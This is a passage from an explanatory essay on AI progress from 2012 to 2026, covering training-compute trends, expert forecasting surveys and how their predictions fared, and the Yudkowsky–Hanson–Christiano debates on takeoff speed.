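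Speech tests used a common rating scale, but scores from different tests can't be compared directly. In *WaveGlow* (2018), which introduced a faster speech generator, listeners gave a WaveNet 3.89 and real recordings 4.27. In WaveNet's original English test, the scores were 4.21 and 4.55. A graph of these scores would show WaveNet getting worse, although the gap between it and real speech hardly changed. The later test used different recordings, and listeners rated pleasantness instead of naturalness. Griffin-Lim, a much simpler signal-processing method, scored only 0.06 below WaveNet in that test, well within the margin of error.

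AlphaGo and the Dota bot played famous opponents in front of crowds, while the VAE, the GAN and the Transformer were presented in papers. Those three also used the least computing power of the entries in the table with known figures. The Transformer used about one twenty-thousandth as much as AlphaGo Zero. Someone ranking the results of 2017 by publicity or computing power would therefore have placed the Transformer far too low.

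Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, suggest that media attention might justify the high cost of training AlphaGo Zero, though they had no inside knowledge of DeepMind's reasons. They cite a rough estimate of $35 million, compared with $4.6 million for the language model GPT-3 in 2020.

### "AI and Compute"

Amodei and Hernandez wanted to measure one of the inputs to AI progress, and chose computing power because they considered it much easier to quantify than data or better algorithms. They selected results that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. Where possible, they counted the operations needed for each training example and multiplied by the number of examples processed. Otherwise they estimated the total from the hardware, usually assuming that graphics processors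 ran at a third of their maximum speed.

Their starting point was AlexNet, the 2012 object-recognition network from Hinton's group. It trained for five to six days on two graphics processors, each capable of 0.00158 petaflop/s:

$$2\times 0.00158\times 5.5\times 0.33\approx 0.0057\ \text{petaflop/s-days}$$

Counting operations gave 0.0054, so the two methods agreed well. Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three. For the Transformer, Vaswani and colleagues reported 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, or 0.27 petaflop/s-days, three times OpenAI's estimate of 0.089. The assumption about processor speed would account for almost exactly that gap.

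Errors of this size matter little next to the main result, which was that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That is about 18.2 doublings. The two systems appeared 61 months apart, so the doubling time is

$$\frac{61}{\log_2 300{,}000}\approx\frac{61}{18.2}\approx 3.4\ \text{months}$$

At that rate, compute grows about 11.5-fold in one year and 130-fold in two. Under Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, it would only double in two years. OpenAI calculated that a two-year doubling time would have produced a 7-fold increase over the whole period. (The original post gave 3.5 months and compared it with an 18-month doubling time, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*.)

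Better chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from spending more to use many chips at once, which limited how long it could last. OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, and estimated the world's annual hardware budget at $1 trillion. If prices stayed the same, a $5 million system growing tenfold a year would cost $500 billion after five years. OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually slow the trend but thought it could continue for several more years. Two months later, Carey (2018) called the growth "astoundingly fast" in *Interpreting AI compute trends* and examined what would happen if it continued.

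### Later estimates

Compute didn't keep growing at that rate. GPT-3 came 31 months after AlphaGo Zero, and on the 2018 trend it would have used more than 500 times as much compute. An analysis by Alex Lyzhov, which Sevilla and colleagues cite, found that it used only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

Sevilla and several of his co-authors later founded the research group Epoch AI, which still tracks training compute. Their 2022 paper covers 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15.

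| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 15 systems | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 31 systems | 2012–2017 | 3.7 months | 9.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 93 systems | 2012–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 16 largest-scale systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI, leading language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 5× |

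For the years OpenAI studied, the larger dataset gives nearly the same answer, so the 2018 estimate described its own period reasonably well, but extending it to later years would have been a mistake. Sevilla and colleagues offer two explanations for the change. Either a single trend slowed after 2017, or companies began a separate series of very large systems with AlphaGo in late 2015, and OpenAI's trend line ran from the ordinary series up to the new one. They prefer the second explanation because it fits later developments better and because the large systems had far bigger budgets. But they picked the large-scale systems by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match, and they say they are not confident in the distinction.

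The trend in training compute is especially uncertain for game-playing programs. Compute doubled every six months in vision and every five months in language. For 13 game-playing systems, the best estimate of the doubling time was 4.5 months, but the range was wide enough to include a decline in compute. AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master also distort the trend in the largest training runs. With both included, the 95% range for the doubling time after 2016 is 2.3 to 19.3 months.

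Training compute has grown more slowly than OpenAI's estimate, but the growth has lasted much longer. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The 2018 trend would have reached that level by early 2021. Training Grok 4 still took about 3,300 times as much compute as training AlphaGo Zero, equivalent to a doubling every eight months for nearly eight years.

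One source of this growth may soon run out. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training. It estimates that runs will reach nine months around 2027, and that runs longer than that don't make economic sense.

### What lists of milestones leave out

Any trend across milestones depends on which milestones are chosen. Compute doubled at least once every 1.6 months between the VAE in December 2013 and AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, but about once every nine months between the GAN in June 2014 and the Transformer in June 2017. All four systems are in the table at the start of this section, and either pair is a reasonable choice.

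OpenAI's trend depends on judgements about which systems to include and how to estimate their compute. OpenAI left out the VAE, the GAN and the Transformer because they used only modest compute, and said so in an appendix. But its chart included DeepMind's Atari player, at 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about a two-hundredth of AlexNet's figure. For Google's 2016 translation system, the estimate from hardware was about 2.5 petaflop/s-days, which OpenAI multiplied by roughly 32 because the version Google used in its products had much more training data. This adjustment reduces the doubling time between AlexNet and that system from 5.5 months to 3.5.

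The seven cases here leave out other celebrated results from the same years. Residual networks, published in 2015, made very deep networks trainable and supplied the building blocks of AlphaGo Zero. In January 2017 the program Libratus beat four top professionals at poker, a game with hidden cards. Sevilla and colleagues left a few systems out of their trend because those systems used unusually little compute, often in newer areas such as poker. Leaving out such systems makes heavy compute use look more typical of progress than it was.

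Lists of milestones rarely include failures. Eight days after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol ended, Microsoft released the chatbot Tay, then withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist messages. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a project to have IBM's Watson advise on treatment, and shelved it in 2016. In August 2017, two days before the Dendi match, DeepMind and the games company Blizzard released a version of StarCraft II for AI research, but DeepMind's first agents made no significant progress on the full game. A DeepMind program did reach the game's top league in 2019, but a list that contains only the Dota result gives the impression that reinforcement learning could already handle complex video games in general in 2017.

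Lists also leave out the intermediate steps, which makes later results look more sudden. Silver and colleagues describe two decades of chess programs that learned. NeuroChess won 13% of its games against the program GnuChess in the 1990s, KnightCap reached human master level, Meep beat international masters in 13 of 15 games, and DeepChess played like a strong grandmaster by 2016. None of them could compete with the best conventional programs. Someone who knows only Deep Blue and AlphaZero misses the 20 years between them, when learned evaluation kept improving.

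Selection also happens within projects. Sevilla and colleagues count only the final training run, because papers often don't report the earlier ones. The total compute used for a milestone, including abandoned designs and failed runs, therefore exceeds the published figure by an unknown amount. Demonstrations are also chosen because they work. Goodfellow and colleagues printed random samples from their GAN and stated that they had not picked the best, but the same can't be said of the famous row of faces. For other demonstrations, Irpan suggested a rule of thumb the day after the Dota match: if a demo or paper doesn't show something, assume that nobody has yet proved it works.

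## What researchers forecast and how the forecasts fared

Surveys of AI researchers record what the field expected beforehand, whereas the row of faces and the compute chart were put together after the results were in. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues set out to survey everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, in 2015. They contacted 1,634 researchers, and 352 replied.

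The survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016, starting seven weeks after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol ended. WaveNet, the Transformer, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and the Dota 2 bot all appeared after it closed.

### The 2016 survey

The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues defined as unaided machines doing every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016).

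Half the respondents gave the number of years until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing (the fixed-probabilities format). The other half gave the probability that it would exist after 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years format). Both sets of answers describe points on the same probability curve, so they should agree, but they didn't. The first group's median estimate for a 50% chance was 40 years, while the second group's median probability at 40 years was only 30%.

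Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves from both groups. The averaged curve gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

Respondents disagreed widely about when machines would do every task better than people. Those who took their first degree in Asia gave it a 50% chance within 30 years, while those who took theirs in North America gave it a 50% chance within 74. Some respondents answered a different question, about when machines could do every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% only after 122 years, 77 years later than the combined forecast for every task. Machines that do every task better than people could also do every job, so the gap probably reflects the wording and order of the questions more than any view about technology.

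Earlier surveys had put the 50% date between 2035 and 2050. Researchers gave a later date just after AlphaGo's win, but most of the earlier surveys had used a less demanding definition. The one that Grace and colleagues adapted required only that a machine could do most professions as well as a typical person.

### The later surveys

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed authors from the 2018 conferences in late 2019 and resurveyed the 2016 respondents. Grace's group repeated its survey in 2022 and 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports both sets of results.

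| Survey | Respondents | What machines must do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| Late 2019, new sample | 296 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
| Late 2019, people from the 2016 survey | 49 | As in 2016 | 2076 (the same people gave 2062 in 2016) |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | As in 2016 | 2060 |
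| October 2023 | 2,778 | As in 2016 | 2047 |

Researchers seem to have barely changed their forecasts in response to the results of 2017 and 2018, but to have moved them 13 years earlier in response to the language models of 2022 and 2023.

The 13-year shift seems to reflect a real change in opinion. The two surveys used nearly identical questions, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between them. The 2023 sample was larger because Grace's group recruited from six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the old and new venues held similar opinions. The change was also statistically significant among respondents given the fixed-probabilities format (*p* = 0.0001). Even respondents given the fixed-years format, which produces later dates, put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

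Respondents did not say why they had changed their minds. Open letters about the risks of AI and the first serious attempts at regulation came in the same year, though these were themselves largely reactions to the new language models.

The evidence about 2017 and 2018 is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues' survey is the closest in time, and its date of 2060 is almost the same as the 2058 they calculated from the 2016 answers with their own method. But their definition was easier to satisfy, which should have produced an earlier date. Respondents may therefore have come to expect slower progress even though the date barely changed. Among the 49 people who answered the original question again, the forecast moved 14 years later, although a group that small could have shifted by chance. AI Impacts warns in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that Zhang and colleagues reworded or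 altered many of the questions.

Respondents in 2019 expected AI to write bestsellers, assemble LEGO sets and compose Top 40 songs sooner than respondents in 2016 had. They gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the earlier survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Transformer-based language models such as BERT may explain this change. So the text results of 2017 and 2018 may well have affected forecasts for writing without affecting the distant date for HLMI.

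In 2022 and 2023, however, researchers gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks than they had in 2016. Part of the shift was unavoidable, because if researchers in 2016 expected a task to be feasible by 2021 and nobody had managed it by 2022, the forecast could only move later.

The forecasts also depend on how the answers are combined. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and aggregating them both require judgement. From the same 2016 answers, Grace and colleagues got 2049 for the bestseller milestone and Zhang and colleagues got 2059. For HLMI, the 2016 answers give dates from 2057 to 2061, so the one-year difference between the 2016 and 2022 surveys is too small to be meaningful. The 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is too large to explain this way. Forecasts for the automation of every occupation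 moved further, from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022 and then to 2116 in 2023.

On balance, researchers' long-range forecasts stayed flat or slipped later until 2022, then moved sharply earlier. This trend doesn't measure the effect of AlphaGo's win over Lee, which respondents already knew about in 2016. It also doesn't separate the effect of AlphaZero or the Transformer from that of everything else that happened between 2016 and 2022. The forecast wait still fell from 45 years in 2016 to about 38 in 2022, because an unchanged date gets closer as time passes.

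Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 responded. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that this did little to distort the results, because the invitation described the topic only vaguely and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. People who had studied in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond and expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier, so a fully representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. Grace still sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and treats them as rough estimates.

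### Scoring the 32 narrow tasks

The forecast for 2061 can't be checked yet, but the 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower tasks, many of which respondents expected to be feasible within a decade. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to.

Levermore (2023) checked the fixed-probabilities answers in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. He allowed a year for a laboratory to do the work, so he tested what respondents had expected within five and a half years. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, and estimated that respondents had expected about nine.

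The total could be right even if the forecasts for individual tasks were wrong, so Levermore also calculated a Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability *p* that a forecaster gave and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A 90% forecast for something that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a 10% forecast scores 0.81. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random averages 0.33.

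Levermore rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, and his table of medians is enough to reproduce the calculation.

| Forecast | Achieved | Not achieved | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 3 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 10% | 6 | 18 | 5.04 |
| Total | 10 | 22 | 6.80 |

The score was 0.21 (6.80 divided by 32). It would have been 0.27 if every forecast had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if every forecast had been 1.5 times closer. Levermore concludes that the experts did fairly well and people should trust them slightly more on the questions still open.

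A forecaster who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that AI actually achieved, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known that share in 2016, but the comparison suggests that the experts' accuracy came mostly from getting the overall pace right. They did have some idea which tasks would come first, since randomly reassigning their forecasts among the tasks worsens the score to about 0.27 on average. Levermore tried one random reassignment and got 0.31, which was an unlucky draw.

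Researchers tended to expect progress too soon in games and too late in text and code. Of the eight tasks with a median forecast of five and a half years or less, AI missed four, and all but the last involved games: beating the best StarCraft II players, beating the best Angry Birds players, outplaying novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes' practice, and folding laundry. Six tasks with a median forecast of ten years arrived early, and four of those involved text or code: writing simple Python programs, answering two kinds of open-ended question, and explaining moves in a game. Levermore found the same pattern, and also found that robotics had progressed more slowly than forecast.

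Researchers surveyed weeks after AlphaGo's victory were therefore too optimistic about games, the area with the most famous recent success. Their forecasts may have missed partly because laboratories put little effort into some of the games. Levermore counted only public achievements, and few well-funded laboratories had a reason to work on Angry Birds.

Some of Levermore's verdicts are also debatable. The StarCraft task required the program to play from a video of the screen, which DeepMind's 2019 program did not do. He marked the task of beating professional testers at all Atari games as not achieved, although DeepMind's Agent57 had passed the standard human benchmark in 2020 on all 57 games in the usual test set. "All Atari games" could mean those 57 or the several hundred that exist.

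### Four of the tasks ten years on

By mid-2026 the median forecast date had passed for 28 of the 32 tasks. The other four were translating a newly discovered language, writing a bestseller, and two mathematics tasks.

One of the mathematical tasks was to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates. The median forecast was that this would take 35 years, until 2051. In November 2025, about nine years after the forecast, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, compared with 90 for the best human entrant.

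The other task had the longest median forecast of all, 50 years. It required AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems good enough for top journals, and to come up with the theorems as well. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The proofs are clearly good enough, and there are so many that it is hard to deny that AI now produces them routinely. But people had posed those problems, so whether AI has achieved the task, 40 years ahead of the median, depends on how strictly one reads the requirement to come up with the theorems.

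The median forecast for reading aloud was ten years, or 2026, which may turn out to be about right. In tests by Varadhan and colleagues, the best commercial voices already passed for human as often as actors did. But the survey's standard was speech that would fool an *expert* listener, and a sound engineer listening to a whole chapter would be harder to fool.

The Go task was to beat the best players after training on no more games than they had played. AI Impacts gave respondents an estimate of 50,000 games for Lee Sedol's lifetime. AlphaGo Zero needed roughly 50 times that many to surpass the program that had beaten Lee. The median forecast was that the task would be feasible within 8.5 years, a period that ended at the end of 2024. Later researchers concentrated on making Go programs stronger or harder to exploit. A large laboratory may be able to do the task if it tried, which is enough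 to count as "feasible", but no public result has shown whether one could.

### Brooks's dated predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, thought people were expecting too much too soon. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every January until 2050. For many of them he gave a "no earlier than" date, such as 2048 for a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog.

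Brooks's most relevant prediction was that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers about it, though he did not say what it was. In his January 2024 scorecard, he decided that large language models were the next big thing and that the 2017 Transformer paper was the earlier work. His timing was good, and he was right that important work had already been published, but his verdict is generous because large language models are a form of deep learning.

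"No earlier than" predictions are also easier to get right than the survey's medians. They fail only if the event happens before the stated date, so a forecaster can lower the risk by choosing an early one.

### The record since 2024

Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. Almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

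Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. It did so 21 months after the survey. In 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Tetlock and Karger, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). A quarter of the experts gave it 81% or more, and a quarter gave it 30% or less (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

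He was also too cautious about FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers. In 2025 he forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue growth. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July.

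Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small gain, although the score had doubled and the next doublings would be much more visible.

These misses are related because mathematics, coding scores and revenue all depended on whether the faster trend continued, so forecasters who got that wrong would be wrong about all three. Forecasters were right about some broader effects. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and he thinks there has been none.

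One group forecast benchmark results much better. Epoch AI scored the forecasts that 421 people had made of where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most of these people came through the AI Digest project's newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
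| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion a year | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Some of the forecasts were less bold than the starting figures suggest, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7% while the survey was open, and the revenue figure was several months old. Even so, people who expected fast progress underestimated revenue by almost half. Those who expected HLMI before 2030 were no more accurate than the rest, so these results do little to support their longer-range views.

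### The panel's forecasts in 2026

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and superforecasters gave 2047. Both groups answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, an AI system must outperform a worker at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

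This is an easier target than HLMI, yet the experts' date is three years later than the one from the 2023 survey, partly because of how the question was asked. Panelists first estimated the chance that more than half of them would *agree* before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median was 80%. The 2050 date assumes that this happens. Multiplying 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median date gives about a 40% chance by 2050, though medians from separate questions can't be combined exactly. Panelists may also agree only well after the technology exists.

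Similar wording had already caused confusion. *Introducing LEAP*, a 2025 summary of the panel's first results, reported that the average expert gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. A reader objected that panelists had actually estimated what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030.

In the same survey round, experts forecast the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, here 80%. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, close to the forecast for the end of 2026.

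Panelists have come to expect slightly larger effects from AI. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, 74% gave a second rating within one point of their first. They all answered before AI solved the Millennium Prize problem.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The staff know the technology well, but they also chose to work for a company that builds it.

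In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecasting that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that by the end of that year it would match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These forecasts can be checked much sooner than the survey forecasts of HLMI. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replied that people were updating too quickly, since faster AI research is not evidence that AI will soon master fields where data are harder to collect.

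## The dispute over what the milestones implied

The surveys collected dates and probabilities but little of the reasoning behind them. A smaller group of writers argued in public, mostly between 2017 and 2019, about what the new results meant. Some thought AlphaGo Zero showed how suddenly advanced AI could arrive, while others expected deep learning to stall well before it produced advanced AI.

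### AlphaGo Zero and "foom"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson had disagreed since 2008 about "foom", their word for one AI system improving so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought this could happen, and Hanson doubted it.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As he understood Hanson, sudden gains were unlikely because ability depends on a large stock of accumulated knowledge, and because adapting AI to any field takes specialised components from many companies. But AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and became stronger, and one laboratory built it from a single network and existing ideas. Go programs had also gone from never beating a professional to far beyond human level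 in about two years. Most of Yudkowsky's own argument had been about AI that improves itself, but this rapid gain happened without self-improvement. He admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

Hanson replied that the question was how fast one system could gain on everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Programmers already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting lines to data, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most real problems require complicated combinations of such tools. He thought progress, averaged over all fields, had been so slow that human-level AI might take centuries. In *How Different AGI Software*, a summary of his view after an exchange about Go programs, he adds that most innovation comes in many small steps and that big jumps are rare. According to AI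 Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, examples of big jumps in a system's performance could change his mind.

One reader of Hanson's reply suggested that a long run of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Language models have since followed this pattern. GPT-3, released in 2020, had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but over 100 times as many parameters, and it could translate, answer questions and write simple code without a separate component for each task. Hanson's estimate of centuries now looks far too long.

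Yudkowsky's reading of AlphaGo Zero held up less well on the value of human knowledge. Language models learned it from text rather than discarding it, which is why they are useful in so many fields. No laboratory has overtaken the rest of the world either, and several companies now sell models of similar strength. Yudkowsky later said that reality had turned out even more extreme than his side of the debate, because such simple systems generalise and improve with more computing power. He also accepted that this made it more plausible that AI could spend some time at interesting levels below superintelligence.

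### Christiano's gradual takeoff

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a case for gradual change that didn't depend on Hanson's view of software. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is slow only by comparison. At 3% growth, output takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires annual growth of

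$$2^{1/4}-1\approx 19\%$$

AI Impacts searched historical estimates for the opposite pattern, in which output doubles without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found this pattern only before 3000 BC.

Christiano argued that a worse version of a technology usually comes first because it is easier to build. If a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect as the most powerful kind, the world will be changing quickly before anyone builds the most powerful kind. He accepted nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception. He thought the best argument against his view was that chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of ours and make almost no technology, so a modest change in design can have an enormous effect. He answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to make technology, whereas developers will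 try to make each AI system as useful as possible.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their debate, Yudkowsky objected that smooth progress in technology need not have smooth effects. His examples included AlphaGo and Bitcoin. Nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also expected regulation to keep weaker AI from transforming the economy, so that growth would stay near 5% a year until a superintelligent AI killed everyone. Christiano was not certain of his own position and still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

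By December 2026 world output had not doubled within four years or within one, so the main predictions of Christiano and Yudkowsky were both still unresolved. AI did become a big business before superintelligence, as Christiano expected. But the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had passed $90 billion a year by July, was less than a tenth of one percent of world output, and Yudkowsky expected AI to have barely changed the economy at this stage. If AI surpasses the best human researchers in 2027, as some forecasters now think likely, there may not be time for a four-year doubling to come first. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to using economic growth to judge these predictions at all.

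The two men did find one disagreement they could settle by a fixed date. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, but it is weak evidence because both had thought a gold unlikely.

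### Smoke without a fire alarm

In October 2017, the month of the AlphaGo Zero paper, Yudkowsky also published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that no result short of AGI itself would produce general agreement that AGI was near.

The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky attributes this to fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it makes leaving socially acceptable because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

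Yudkowsky argued that when a program reaches an impressive milestone, AI may have advanced, or the task may have been easier than people thought. The tasks that AI masters first, he said, tend to be the ones whose difficulty people overestimated most. He thought Deep Blue had mostly shown that chess was easier than people had believed. AlphaGo's methods looked more general to him, but he said nobody could know whether its win meant that AGI was ten years away.

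He didn't expect experts to sense that AGI was close either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and helped achieve it two years later. Work at the frontier always feels difficult, so researchers who judge by that feeling will say AGI is decades away until very late. A reader compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, where the expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the last one.

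At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known researchers for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another named scoring 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. The best systems then scored 50% to 60%. A pretrained Transformer reached 90% in 2019, so the second prediction was probably right, but only narrowly.

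The reception of the milestones mostly supports Yudkowsky. He and Hanson drew opposite conclusions from the same Go program, and the survey date for high-level machine intelligence hardly moved until 2022. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists other achievements, including chess, passing a Turing test and driving cars, that people had once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI has since managed them, but most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent. According to the article, Olympiad gold could have served as an alarm if people had widely agreed on it beforehand. They had not, and the 2025 result settled little. Even after AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, forecasters still disagreed about whether superintelligence was a year away or much further.

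ChatGPT and GPT-4 came closest to an alarm. Within a year the survey's forecast date moved 13 years earlier, and many prominent researchers signed public warnings. They didn't agree on a date, which suggests that people can act on disputed evidence more readily than Yudkowsky's essay implies. The essay's central claim is also hard to disprove, because any remaining disagreement counts in its favour. Yudkowsky imagined AI solving hard problems faster and faster while sceptics pointed out that it still couldn't hold a sensible conversation. Progress in mathematics in 2026 looks much like the first part of that scenario, but AI had learned to hold a sensible conversation years earlier.

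### Marcus on data, transfer and built-in structure

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thought deep learning might be approaching a wall. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) lists ten problems and argues that most of them arise because neural networks do well on examples similar to their training data and badly on anything outside that range.

He illustrates this with a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to output the same binary number they received. The training examples were all even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. A person would see the rule at once, but the networks handled only new even numbers and failed on odd ones, giving 14 (1110) for 15 (1111).

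Marcus found the same weakness in newer systems. A program that played the Atari game Breakout well failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly up the screen. Sixteen systems that answered questions about a passage averaged 75% accuracy, which fell to 36% when researchers inserted a distracting sentence. People also need far less data than deep learning does. Anyone told that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 can say whether they have one, but deep learning had no way to learn from a definition. Marcus wanted to combine deep learning with symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to variables.

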